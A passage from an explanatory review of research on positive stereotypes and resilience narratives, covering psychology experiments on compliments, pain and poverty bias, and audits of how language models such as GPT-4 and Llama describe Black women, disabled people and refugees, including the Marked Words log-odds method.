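Kay and colleagues then asked 154 students how much nature explains the differences between Black and white people, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.0 after the article about athletic ability, 4.9 after the one about intelligence and 5.1 after the one about the seabed. A repeat with 98 students had a similar result. In the last experiment, 107 American adults read about athletic ability, violence or the seabed, and then judged how likely various men were to cheat or commit a crime. Those who had read about athletic ability rated men with stereotypically Black names at 5.3 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.5 among those who had read that Black people are more violent and 4.4 among those who had read about the seabed.

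Surprisingly, a compliment led to more suspicion than an insult did, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small. Psychologists usually count a result as significant if its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a difference, is below 0.05. The main tests in these five experiments all gave values between 0.018 and 0.041, whereas a reliable effect would normally produce a few much smaller ones. The only replication in the paper is by the same team.

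Kay and colleagues also note that they tested a single stereotype, and that their articles cited *Science* and *Nature* and so may have suggested a biological cause. Most AI-generated praise cites no sources, but the persona at the mirror does present strength as inherited. Researchers could easily show readers her description and ask them the same question about nature.

### Strength, hardship and pain

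*A Superhumanization Bias in Whites' Perceptions of Blacks* (Waytz, Hoffman and Trawalter, 2015) defines superhumanization as crediting people with supernatural, extrasensory or magical qualities. Researchers who audit generated text now use the word more loosely, for extraordinary strength or endurance. In the first experiment, 30 white American students sorted faces and words. They were faster when Black faces shared a key with words such as "ghost", "wizard" and "magic", and white faces with words such as "person" and "citizen", than when the pairing was reversed. In two further experiments, with 27 and 34 people, a face appeared for 35 milliseconds before each word. Participants recognized superhuman words faster than human ones after a Black face, but there was no difference after a white face.

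The team also asked 94 white Americans questions such as which of two people, one Black and one white, was more likely to have skin that could withstand burning coals. Participants tended to pick the Black person, but they had to choose someone, so their answers don't show that they believed anyone has such skin. In a final experiment, participants who superhumanized Black people more were also more likely to think that Black people feel less pain than white people. This is a correlation, and a general prejudice could explain both answers.

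Waytz and colleagues excluded ordinary toughness from their definition, so their results offer little evidence about a woman whom a model describes as strong. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012), is more relevant. It found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. The researchers traced this to assumptions about status and hardship rather than to race as such. A 2016 *Correction* weakened the evidence from Black participants, reporting that in one experiment the difference was only marginal among the 27 in the main analysis, although it was clear among all 32 recruited.

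Research on poverty provides much better evidence that people believe hardship toughens others. *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, by Cheek and Shafir, reports 18 studies, including one with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how badly various events, from minor to major, would affect someone poor or someone better off. They consistently thought the same event would hurt the poor person less. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020), this was because they believed hardship had hardened the poor. Shafir said this belief is often false, since chronic stress can make the next setback worse.

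Participants thought that poor people, even five-year-olds, would suffer less, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported. Participants with low incomes thought this about other poor people but not about themselves.

In *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty*, Cheek, Bandt-Law and Sinclair report four studies with 3,052 people. Participants thought that abuse did less harm to poor women, and this belief led them to neglect poor victims. The researchers compare the belief to the saying "what doesn't kill you makes you stronger".

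That saying could be the moral of many resilience narratives, and these studies show that plenty of people already believe it. They also support Karnani's worry that a flattering picture of the poor gives governments an excuse to do less. But participants were not shown an uplifting story first, so it is still only a reasonable guess that a steady supply of such stories helps sustain the belief.

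### Paralympic coverage and other inspiring portrayals

If critics of the supercrip are right about low expectations, coverage of exceptional athletes might not improve attitudes to other disabled people, or might make them worse. Organizers of the Paralympics hope the coverage will improve those attitudes.

Kate Ferrara, Jan Burns and Hayley Mills (2015) showed 114 students footage of either Olympic athletes or athletes with intellectual disabilities competing at Paralympic level. The students' implicit attitudes to disability, measured with a test of automatic associations, improved in both groups, so it is hard to credit the Paralympic footage with the improvement. Watching any elite sport may lift people's mood, or people may do better the second time they take the test.

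In *Inspired by the Paralympics* (2018), Anne Bartsch and colleagues showed people television spots for the Games that evoked different levels of empathy. Viewers who felt more empathy became more interested in para-sport and had more favourable attitudes to disabled people, partly because they found the spots uplifting. This study is the best evidence in this section for inspiring coverage, and it counts against objecting to every case of being moved by a disabled athlete.

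Neither experiment tests the critics' claim very directly, because neither compared a heroic film about an athlete with a plain film about the same athlete. The choice of outcome also matters, because a viewer may feel warmer towards disabled people and still be surprised that one works as an accountant. To detect this, researchers would have to ask viewers what they expect of disabled people in ordinary jobs, or whether they would pay for a ramp.

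Disabled people's own responses are also less uniform than the criticism suggests. Lingling Zhang and Beth Haller (2013), in *Consuming Image*, surveyed 359 disabled people about the media and their sense of identity. Respondents thought the media portrayed them unrealistically. But those who saw more supercrip portrayals tended to affirm their disability identity, while those who saw more portrayals of disabled people as ill or disadvantaged tended to deny it. The survey doesn't establish whether the portrayals shaped people's identities or whether people at ease with being disabled notice different stories. Still, the findings are consistent with some athletes' preference for a flattering cliché over invisibility, and they suggest that Norwell's guilt about the Paralympics is one reaction among several.

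### Hearing the praise and living up to it

In the five studies reported in Siy and Cheryan's *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (2013), women and US-born Asian Americans heard someone from outside their group voice a positive stereotype, such as "women are nurturing" or "Asians are good at math". They felt worse than people who had heard no such remark, and thought less of the speaker. Siy and Cheryan attribute this to a wish to be seen as an individual, which is strong in individualistic cultures such as the United States. That would also explain why a woman can be pleased when her sister calls her "a strong Black woman" but irritated when a stranger does.

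The speakers in these studies were talking directly to another person. A disabled user is in a similar position to that person when she asks a chatbot for help with a job application and gets a paragraph about her inspiring journey. A reader who comes across a fictional blind biologist isn't being addressed, and might only be mildly annoyed. Czopp, Kay and Cheryan (2015) reviewed the research on such compliments in *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's (2015) summary of the review, positive stereotypes have some good effects, but their effects on relations between people and between groups are mostly bad. The reviewers are leading researchers in the field and ran many of the studies themselves, so their review is not an independent assessment.

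The possible harm to Black women develops more slowly. The superwoman schema, the five-part framework that Erving and colleagues used, comes from eight focus groups that the nursing researcher Cheryl Woods-Giscombé (2010) held with 48 African American women. The women traced the obligation to be strong to racism and sexism, lessons from mothers and grandmothers, and having been let down before. They said it had helped them and their families survive, but that its drawbacks included strained relationships, putting off self-care, and stress that they felt in their bodies.

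Woods-Giscombé and colleagues later turned these themes into a questionnaire. In 2019 they reported that women with higher scores tended to have more stress, more symptoms of depression and poorer sleep. Roxanne Donovan and Lindsey West (2015) surveyed 92 Black women at college and found that stress was more strongly linked to depression among those who endorsed the Strong Black Woman ideal at moderate or high levels. They found no such difference for anxiety. Jasmine Abrams and colleagues (2019) surveyed 194 Black women and found that self-silencing (keeping one's needs and feelings to oneself) accounted for much of the link between the ideal and depression.

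Amani Allen and colleagues (2019) found that parts of the ideal may protect women. They measured allostatic load, the wear on the body from long-term stress, in 208 African American women in the San Francisco Bay Area. Racial discrimination was less strongly linked to this wear among women who felt obliged to look strong and suppress emotion, and more strongly linked among those who felt driven to succeed or obliged to help others. Hiding emotion may protect a Black woman in a hostile workplace, though it may also make her lonelier at home.

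These surveys show that the ideal often accompanies distress, but not that it causes distress. A woman with three dependants and no savings, for example, has good reason both to call herself strong and to be depressed. The surveys also measured what women believe about themselves, not what they had been reading, so they can't be used to estimate how reading the phrase in a chatbot's answer affects women. They still give writers good reason to be careful with it.

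### Role-playing a refugee's journey with a chatbot

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova et al., 2026) reports experiments in which a language model led people through a hardship story. The experiments involved 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya and used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In the role-play version, the model prompted participants to imagine that they had fled a conflict and arrived alone in a foreign country. Over twelve rounds, the story moved from leaving home, through a journey and a border crossing, to a first act of kindness and a new start. At each stage, the model described the setting in a sentence or two and prompted participants to say what they felt or would do.

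Other participants had a conversation that encouraged empathy, an interview about their own views, or a discussion that corrected false beliefs about refugees. A comparison group chatted with the model about cats and dogs. The researchers measured general perceptions of refugees (such as whether they seem warm and trustworthy), support for them (compassion, a sense of duty and willingness to help), and agreement with policies such as access to social services. The table shows how far the role-play raised support and policy agreement above the comparison group's levels, on scales from 0 to 100.

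| Experiment | Support for refugees | Agreement with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 554 people | 9.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Kenya, 250 people | 12.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Britain, a second 554 people | 7.7 points | 7.6 points (not significant) |
| The same people two weeks later | 5.9 points (not significant) | 9.6 points (not significant) |

In the first British experiment, role-play raised support more than the other conversations did. It also raised support more than a written flyer of facts about refugees, both in that experiment and in the Kenyan one. Two weeks later, the estimates were still positive but too uncertain to show that the effect had lasted. All the answers were self-reported, so nobody knows whether participants went on to donate or volunteer.

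One conversation about imagined exile made people say they would do more for refugees. Critics who argue that hardship stories only make comfortable people feel better have to account for this result, and a charity could reasonably consider it when deciding what to put on its website.

However, none of the conversations changed perceptions of refugees. Participants became more willing to help but did not see refugees as any warmer or more trustworthy. Malkki saw much the same in aid officials, who helped refugees without trusting their accounts. The script also leaves the conflict and the country unnamed, and the instructions told the model to focus on "humanity and feelings". A participant could finish all twelve rounds without learning about an actual war or asylum rule.

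The experiments didn't specifically test resilience, because participants imagined the refugee's feelings themselves and could make the refugee frightened, bored or furious. To find out whether portraying refugees as noble helps, researchers would need to compare a refugee who endures everything cheerfully with one who complains about the food and wants to sue the border agency. They would also need to test whether people who warm to the cheerful refugee become less willing to admit the one who complains, as Nayeri fears. It would also be worth asking refugees what they think of such portrayals.

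Disability research suggests a risk in asking people to imagine someone else's life. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (2015), Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven had sighted participants try simple tasks in a blindfold. Afterwards, the participants judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than did those who hadn't worn one. They had experienced only the first few minutes of blindness, whereas most blind people have had years of practice. Refugees' situation is somewhat different, but simulating the worst days of a refugee's life might similarly raise sympathy and lower respect.

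### From human-written stories to generated ones

Readers who don't know whether a journalist or a model wrote a profile should react to it the same way in either case. If they do, experiments with human-written stories are a fair guide to the effects of a single generated one. The experiments are a weaker guide when readers know a model wrote the profile. Those readers may discount its compliments as automatic, or trust them more because a machine seems to have no motive to flatter.

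None of the experiments described here gave people a generated inspirational profile to read. The refugee study comes closest, but its participants wrote half of the story. Researchers could cheaply fill this gap by showing some people the first profile of Joan Petrie and others the second, then asking how urgently the school should repair the lift, whether they would want Petrie to teach their children, and how they feel about their own lives. The readers should include wheelchair users, who may react quite differently to the radiant smile.

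If the two profiles had the same effect, that would not answer the strongest objections, which concern the effect of reading hundreds of such stories. In a better test, people would use a chatbot for several months, with one group's version adjusted to write more like the second profile, and researchers would measure their expectations of disabled people before and after. Companies that run chatbots already compare versions of their models on large numbers of users, so they are much better placed to do this than a university psychology department with a few hundred students.

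## Word counts in generated self-descriptions

The description of the Black woman at the mirror is a single text, which proves little about a model. To find out whether OpenAI's models usually wrote about Black women this way, Cheng and colleagues generated 2,700 personas and compared the words in them. Other researchers have since reused their method, Marked Personas, on later models.

The groups in these studies differ by race and gender. None of the word counts below covers disabled people, refugees or poor people.

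### From prompt to word list

Cheng and colleagues combined five racial or ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle-Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to make 15 groups. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six prompts about each group and collected 15 answers to each prompt, or 90 personas per group from each model.

The shortest prompt was of the form "Describe a Black woman." The longest, borrowed from an experiment with human writers, told the model to convince readers that a Black woman had written the text, without saying so. This prompt comes close to asking for clichés, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They pooled the answers because the top words did not differ significantly between prompts.

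They then looked for words that were unusually common in each group's personas, treating white as the default race and man as the default gender. A word marks Black personas if it is significantly more common in them than in white personas. To mark Black women, a word must be significantly more common in their personas than in all the white personas and, in a separate test, than in all the men's personas. The same word can also mark Latina or Asian women.

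### The formula and a worked example

Simple ratios are a poor way to compare word counts. If "lighthouse" appears three times in the texts about one group and never in the texts about another, the ratio is infinite, even though the difference may be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a formula that the political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn published in 2008 as "Fightin' Words". *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and gives it in full.

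Suppose a word occurs $a$ times among the $A$ words about the marked group and $b$ times among the $B$ words about the default group. It also occurs $p$ times among the $P$ words of a background collection, known as the prior. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as the prior. The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times any other word occurs. The formula adds the prior to both groups' counts and subtracts one group's log-odds from the other's:

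$$\delta = \log\frac{a+p}{(A-a)+(P-p)} - \log\frac{b+p}{(B-b)+(P-p)}$$

The variance of this difference, which is large when the counts are small, is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{a+p} + \frac{1}{b+p}$$

Dividing the difference by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, $z = \delta/\sigma$. Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96.

In an invented example, "resilience" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about the marked group, 4 times in 10,000 words about the default group, and 10 times in a prior of 10,000 words:

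$$\delta = \log\frac{40}{19{,}960} - \log\frac{14}{19{,}986} \approx 1.05$$

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{14} \approx 0.096, \qquad z \approx \frac{1.05}{0.31} \approx 3.4$$

"Resilience" easily passes the z-score threshold. In the raw counts it is 7.5 times as common in the marked group's texts, but after adding the prior its odds are only about 2.9 times as high. The prior shrinks every word's difference towards zero, and it affects rare words most. If "lighthouse" occurs once in the prior, its log-odds difference is 1.39, larger than that of "resilience", but its z-score is only 1.2, so it is excluded.

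If two sets of texts were alike, a word would score above 1.96 about one time in forty by chance. A vocabulary of a few thousand words could produce dozens of false positives in a single comparison. The prior removes some of them, as does the second test for groups such as Black women. But a word near the bottom of a long list still deserves much less trust than one that comes up in several models.

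A high z-score also doesn't mean a big difference. With ten times as much text and the same rates, the log-odds difference for "resilience" would still be 1.05, but z would rise to 10.7. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) report in *More of the Same* that Marked Words is sensitive to the amount of text and tends to pick out common words such as "the" and "be". In Cheng's lists, "or", "could" and "be" mark white personas, and "an" marks Asian ones, presumably because of the phrase "an Asian woman". Mickel and colleagues built a calibrated version of Marked Words, whose prior mixes generated text with ordinary English.

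Cheng and colleagues checked their word lists with two other methods, which picked out many of the same words. One was a classifier that tried to identify a persona's group after the researchers had removed group names, pronouns and other giveaways. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. High accuracy is less impressive for the narrowest groups, since a program that always answered "not a Black woman" would be right 14 times in 15, so the overlap between the methods' word lists is better support for the original lists.

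### Strength and resilience

In GPT-4's personas, the words "strength" and "resilience" distinguish descriptions of Black women, as do "strength" and "resilient" in GPT-3.5's. "Resilience" and "resilient" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of color. In the groups that Cheng and colleagues combined as "other", fewer than one in ten personas contained either word.

The example personas show the contrast more clearly than the lists do. Given the same prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote an Asian woman who says "My strength is my resilience" and hopes to inspire other Asian women, and a white man who walks his dog and plays the guitar. An earlier GPT-3.5 model wrote a white man who describes his job and a hobby ("I work in an office. I like to play tennis.") and a Black woman who describes herself in terms of her race and gender ("I am everything that a Black woman should be.").

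"Strong" is missing from the list for Black women, although it marks Black personas as a whole. The likely reason is that GPT-4 also used it for men, whose list includes "muscular", "athletic" and "jawline". A word marks Black women only if it is more frequent in texts about them than in texts about men, and the test counts "strong" the same way whether it describes a jaw or a character. This would explain why the list omits the best-known word of the Strong Black Woman stereotype.

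Cheng and colleagues scored the personas with VADER, which rates sentiment from −1 to 1 using a dictionary of positive and negative words. The GPT-4 personas averaged 0.83 and the GPT-3.5 personas 0.93. None of the top words was negative, but they averaged only 0.05 because most of them, such as "braids" and "hijab", are neutral. The positive sentiment also depended on a neutral prompt, and it turned negative when the researchers asked for a person "that you dislike".

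The lists are weaker evidence that the models leave out the causes of hardship. The persona at the mirror doesn't mention any, but another Black woman in GPT-3.5's output comes from "a long line of warrior women" who faced oppression, and promises to call out racism. In ChatGPT's personas, the words that mark Black people include "racism", "discrimination" and "systemic", alongside "resilience" and "refuse". Readers would learn from these texts what the speaker has had to be strong against, but rarely what anyone else should do about it.

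The researchers also based the ChatGPT lists on only two of the six prompts, because ChatGPT often or always declined the other four, describing itself as a language model. One of the two was the long prompt about convincing readers, which may well have encouraged talk of racism, among other things.

### Praise that only some groups receive

Some of the marked words contradict stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a top word only for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" were top words only for Black people. "Embrace" and "authentic" marked only nonbinary people. A developer who worried that a model portrayed women as dependent might be pleased with "independent". Cheng and colleagues suspect that such words result from attempts to reduce bias, but they could not check this.

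They use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to argue that these words can still set a group apart. Listeners assume that a speaker mentions things because they are relevant. If a hospital director introduces three surgeons and describes only one as fully qualified, the audience will wonder why that surgeon needed the remark. Similarly, if a model's text describes women as independent but never describes men that way, it implies that men's independence is too obvious to mention.

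Replacing an insulting word with its opposite doesn't make two descriptions equal. But showing a problem requires a pattern across many descriptions, because a single biography may have good reason to call a woman independent, for example if she left a family business to start her own.

One response would be to have the model call everyone independent and powerful. The words would then disappear from the lists, because Marked Words detects only differences between groups, but the writing would be no better. If a company reports that a new model has fewer marked words than the last, that doesn't necessarily mean its descriptions have improved.

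### Lists of known stereotypes

Before using Marked Words, Cheng and colleagues counted words from existing lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. They compared the counts in the generated personas with those in texts by Black and white people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. These participants had described themselves both as they were and as they imagined they would be if they belonged to the other race.

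The generated personas contained more words from the lists than the human texts did. But the models used only words that seem positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", while the human writers used a wider range. None of the generated personas contained "criminal", "lazy" or "uneducated", which are all on the list for Black people. A model that avoids insults can still write more stereotypically than people do, at least by this measure.

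In both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, the white personas contained more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people than the Black personas did. One GPT-3.5 persona begins, "A white man is generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair." This is probably because the list included ordinary compliments such as "tall" and "athletic" but had no entry for the idea that Black women inherit strength from earlier generations. Researchers who start with a list can only find the stereotypes that someone thought to include. Marked Words avoids this problem, although a person still has to decide afterwards which of the words are stereotypes.

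### Thirty stories per group

Self-descriptions lend themselves to generalities about identity, so Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups, with prompts such as "Write a story about a Black woman", and ran the same analysis. For white characters, the only significant words apart from labels and names were neutral ones such as "town". They report that "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguish stories about other groups, especially women of color, and interpret this as the resilience theme again.

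The word lists support this more clearly for some groups than for others. "Hard", "worked" and "determined" are significant for Latine characters, and "dreams" and "independent" are significant for women as a whole. For Black women, the only significant words are "her", "she", "black" and the name "Sheila". A real theme could easily fail to reach significance, because thirty stories is a small sample and plots and names vary a lot. But the story test alone is weak evidence about Black women.

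One of the printed examples fits the theme very well. Delilah Washington, a Black woman at a media company, has often faced racism but has never let it hold her back at work. Her colleagues make insulting remarks, but she works harder than they do and wins a promotion that usually goes to white men. The racism is explicit in the story, but Delilah deals with it by herself, and nobody disciplines her colleagues.

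Jack, the white man in another example, has also "worked hard all his life", and later discovers a strength he didn't know he had. A word counter would score "worked hard" the same in both stories, even though Jack is saving for a trip around the world and a character like Delilah is compensating for other people's prejudice.

### Changing the prompt

One objection to Cheng's method is that every prompt named the group. If a researcher asks for "a Black woman" and gives no other information, the model has little to write about except being a Black woman. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the results depend on the prompt's wording. They used 15 groups similar to Cheng's and five models that anyone can download, from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

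They varied the prompt in two ways. The first was how the model takes on the role:

- The prompt assigns it directly ("You are a Black woman").
- The prompt asks the model to think of such a person.
- The prompt contains the start of an interview, in which the persona has already answered some questions, and the model continues it.

The prompts also varied in how they conveyed race and gender. They used a plain label, a form-like description ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Black' and gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Mensah". Combining these three kinds of label with three roles gave nine types of prompt. The team wrote two versions of each type and, for every persona prompt, collected 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. This produced 27,000 self-descriptions per model, before the team removed refusals and answers in which the model described itself as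 an AI.

"Resilience" and "strength" are still among the ten most frequent marked words for both Black women and Black men, and "resilience" is also on the list for Black nonbinary people. The list for white men includes "computer", "beer" and "honesty". These models therefore seem to associate resilience with Black people in general, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found it concentrated among women.

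In all five models, using a name instead of a plain label and using an interview instead of a direct instruction each significantly lowered the share of Black personas whose self-descriptions contained resilience words (p < 0.001 for both). Each also lowered the total number of marked words of every kind. The first column of figures below gives an estimate, from the team's regression, of how many different marked words a model uses in self-descriptions after the prompt "You are a Black woman". The other columns show the average change from using a name or an interview, across all groups and both writing tasks.

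| Model | Marked words with direct prompt and plain label | Change with a name | Change with an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 27 | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 12 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | about 8 | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 8 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 32 | −18.9 | −15.3 |

These are large effects for a change of wording. Names and interviews also significantly reduced the spread in marked words between groups in every model. Larger models did not necessarily do better. Two of the largest, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, had the most marked words, and the small OLMo model did best.

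Names may reduce stereotypes by leading the model to describe a particular person with characteristics besides race, such as a job or a bad knee. Or the model may not associate a name like Ms. Mensah with being Black. Lutz and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They used Jeanbaptiste as a surname for Black Americans, and one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. The second explanation isn't encouraging, because a prompt that hides a person's race will produce fewer stereotypes about it but won't help a user who wants a biography of a Black woman.

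The interview result is harder to explain away, because most of the interview prompts explicitly state the persona's race and gender. However, Gemma broke character far more often in interviews, and for some groups it did so every time. The researchers discarded those answers, and fewer words reach significance when there is less text to analyze. The fall in Gemma's count may therefore be partly an artifact. But the counts also fell for the two OLMo models and the larger Llama, which almost never broke character.

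In the regression, Hispanic personas had significantly more marked words than white ones in four of the five models, but Black personas did not in any of them. The difference for Black personas is in which words mark them, so someone who compared only the totals might conclude that these models treat Black and white people much the same.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results (2026)* compares six ways of conveying identity to seven models in four writing and advice tasks, and reaches a similar conclusion about prompts. The six methods produced mostly similar results, but they varied enough to change conclusions about bias. The paper warns against relying on a single cue, especially a very explicit one that users seldom type. Cheng's figures come from that kind of cue, so they are probably a high estimate of how often resilience language appears when people use a chatbot for ordinary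 tasks.

Explicit personas are also used in real products. In 2023 Meta gave Instagram and Facebook users an AI character called Liv, whose profile described a "proud Black queer momma of two". *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liv talked about celebrating Juneteenth and about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens, and that a critic later called her a caricature. Meta shut down its AI profiles after they went viral in 2025.

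### Newer models

In March 2026, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues published a follow-up study of later models. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, and last queried them in May 2025. "Resilience" and "Atlanta" were among the 15 most distinctive words for Black personas, and "resilience" was not on the list for any other group. White personas had fewer marked words under the log-odds formula, such as "town" and "hiking".

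This study also answers part of the objection about bare prompts. Some of its prompts gave only a race, while others added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The models still used racially coded words when given the full profile. A prompt describing a married 45-year-old accountant provides plenty of other material, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

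Companies have since replaced these three models. Wang and colleagues tested newer ones, GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B. They gave personas of different races two psychological questionnaires, one about aggression and one about submissive behavior, rather than counting words. Asian male personas scored as more submissive than white male personas in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored as more aggressive than white male personas in the two open-weight models, Qwen and Ministral.

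This suggests that flattering self-descriptions are a poor guide to what else a model associates with a group. A persona may write warmly about community and strength, then agree on a questionnaire that it can't help getting into arguments. Researchers would have to give both tests to the same models to find out how often this happens. The finding also doesn't establish whether the newest models still call Black women resilient, since neither questionnaire is about resilience.

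### What the counts leave out

Word counts ignore how a word is used. "She is tired of hearing how resilient she is" and "her resilience lights up the room" both add one to the total. Counts can also miss a narrative entirely, which may be the more common error. The sentence about Delilah never letting racism get in the way of her career is a standard overcoming narrative, but it contains none of the usual words. Training a model to avoid "resilience" and "strength" would improve its score but could leave stories like Delilah's unchanged. Shomir Wilson, one of Narayanan Venkit's co-authors, told Penn State that auditors need to move beyond detecting words and look at context and narrative depth.

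Word counts don't measure readers' reactions, which *The Impostor is Among Us (2025)* studied by asking people to compare ten AI-generated personas with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction who had little practice at writing personas. Readers found the AI-generated personas more positive and more stereotypical, and thought this made them unrealistic and generic. But they also rated them clearer, more consistent and more informative. Readers can therefore notice the pattern and still prefer the text for other reasons, which may be one reason the pattern persists.

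People also disagree about what counts as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected a companion to answer in a culturally distinctive way. A list of marked words can't settle this disagreement, because "heritage" might strike one user as a cliché and another as the reason for choosing the companion.

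Most people who ask a chatbot for a character or a biography don't specify a group. Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender, then sorted the results by the pronouns and titles the models used. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations where most workers are men.

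The descriptions of women and men still differed. For engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinctive words included "empowered" and "young" for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men. Mickel and colleagues compared such words with those the models used when a prompt specified gender. For each word in one set, they found the word closest in meaning in the other, then averaged the distances. The two sets of words for women resembled each other, as did the two sets for men, and the resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. As the models generated more women, they also generated more descriptions of the same kind. They did this even when the prompt didn't ask for a woman, so the prompt's wording can't explain it. The study covers only gender, and a similar one would be needed to show whether models portray Black or disabled characters as unusually resilient when the prompt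 doesn't ask for such characters.

Finally, a difference between two groups' descriptions might be accurate. Black women in the United States do face more racism than white men, and if many of them think of themselves as strong, a model that never mentioned strength would misrepresent them too. Marked Words only compares one set of generated texts with another, so it can't show whether a difference is exaggerated or accurate. To determine that, researchers need to know how often Black women mention strength when asked to describe themselves.

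## Generated text compared with what people say about themselves

Bombieri and colleagues had three language models write social media posts as disabled people, and compared them with posts that disabled people had written on Reddit. They also had the models write as "a person", without mentioning disability, which helps to show whether a cheerful tone is specific to the posts about disability or common to the models' posts in general.

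### Two sets of posts

Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or just "a disability", and to write a post introducing themselves. The post also had to do one of six things: share experiences of the disability, share the day's emotions, share the day's thoughts, share the day's activities, ask the community a question, or comment on the day's events. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B each answered all 36 combinations ten times, producing 1,080 posts.

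The real posts came from r/disability and from forums for the same five conditions. Mixtral picked out first-person posts about the writer's own disability. It was right only 78% of the time, so three people checked a sample by hand and kept about 1,250 posts. The researchers scored all the posts with VADER, the sentiment dictionary that Cheng's team used, and with a classifier for signs of depression in social media posts.

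| Writer | Posts | Positive | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 360 | 99.7% | none | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 360 | between the other two models | one post | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 360 | 96.4% | 4.2% | none |
| Disabled Reddit users | about 1,250 | 47% | 26.3% | 20.4% |

The other 53% of the Reddit posts were negative, apart from two neutral ones. So disabled people's own posts were mixed, while the generated posts hardly varied. A model that made every disabled character miserable would misrepresent disabled people too.

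*Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), an earlier paper on the same posts, reports that signs of depression appeared in all six forums. In the generated posts, they appeared only when the prompt asked for a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 such posts. The classifier found signs of depression in 15 of Gemini's, which make up its 4.2%, in one of Mixtral's and in none of GPT-4o-mini's.

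### The words and the story

Bombieri and colleagues used the statistic from Marked Words to find which words distinguish the generated posts from the Reddit posts. "Share", "community", "unique", "journey", "grateful", "proud" and "inspire" were more common in the generated posts. "Job", "pain", "school", "doctor", "money" and "tired" were more common in the Reddit posts, as were "dating", "Christmas" and "lawyer", which relate to parts of life other than disability. "Alex" was among the most distinctive words in the generated posts, presumably because the models often used that name for the people they invented.

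The models wrote about difficulty in general terms. "Challenges", "frustrating" and "struggling" were more common in the generated posts, while Reddit users were more likely to write "hate", "worse" and "can't".

The words "accessibility", "barriers" and "ramp" were more common in the generated posts than on Reddit, while Reddit users more often wrote "insurance", "boss", "rent", "denied" and "SSDI", an American benefit for people who can't work because of a disability. A generated post might call for a more inclusive world, but a Reddit user is more likely to mention the office that turned down a claim. Critics complain that inspiring stories leave out the causes of hardship. That complaint is still fair to the extent that the models mention barriers but seldom identify anyone in particular who could remove them.

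Many of the generated posts also follow the arc from challenge through growth to acceptance. In a GPT-4o-mini post, a blind narrator says their journey has had "its challenges" and has also "opened up incredible experiences and opportunities", and now hopes to educate and inspire. In a Mixtral post, a narrator with depression admits that getting out of bed can be very hard, then praises the resilience and strength of "the human spirit" and resolves to keep seeking treatment and build a meaningful life.

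The Reddit posts often have no such resolution. One autistic user describes being constantly close to a meltdown and irritated by nearly everything, and the printed extract ends there. A user of r/blind recalls hating the other blind pupils at school and traces this to insecurity about being blind. The writer now understands something about those years, which is a kind of growth, but the post isn't uplifting and shows the writer having been unfair to people. None of the generated posts that Bombieri and colleagues print contains anything as unflattering.

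The researchers identified this arc by reading the posts and didn't count how many followed it. The printed examples fit it well, but the study doesn't show whether it appears in half of the generated posts or nearly all of them.

### The same models writing as "a person"

Each model also wrote 360 posts as "a person". Almost all were positive too, and almost none showed signs of depression. In one of Gemini's posts, the person does yoga, laundry and some freelance work, eats homemade pasta at sunset and calls it a "perfect ending to a perfect day". Most of the models' cheerfulness therefore has nothing to do with disability.

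Word frequencies help show what is specific to disability. In the table below, a positive z-score means a word was more common in the generated posts attributed to disabled people than in the comparison posts, and a negative score means it was less common. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 in either direction.

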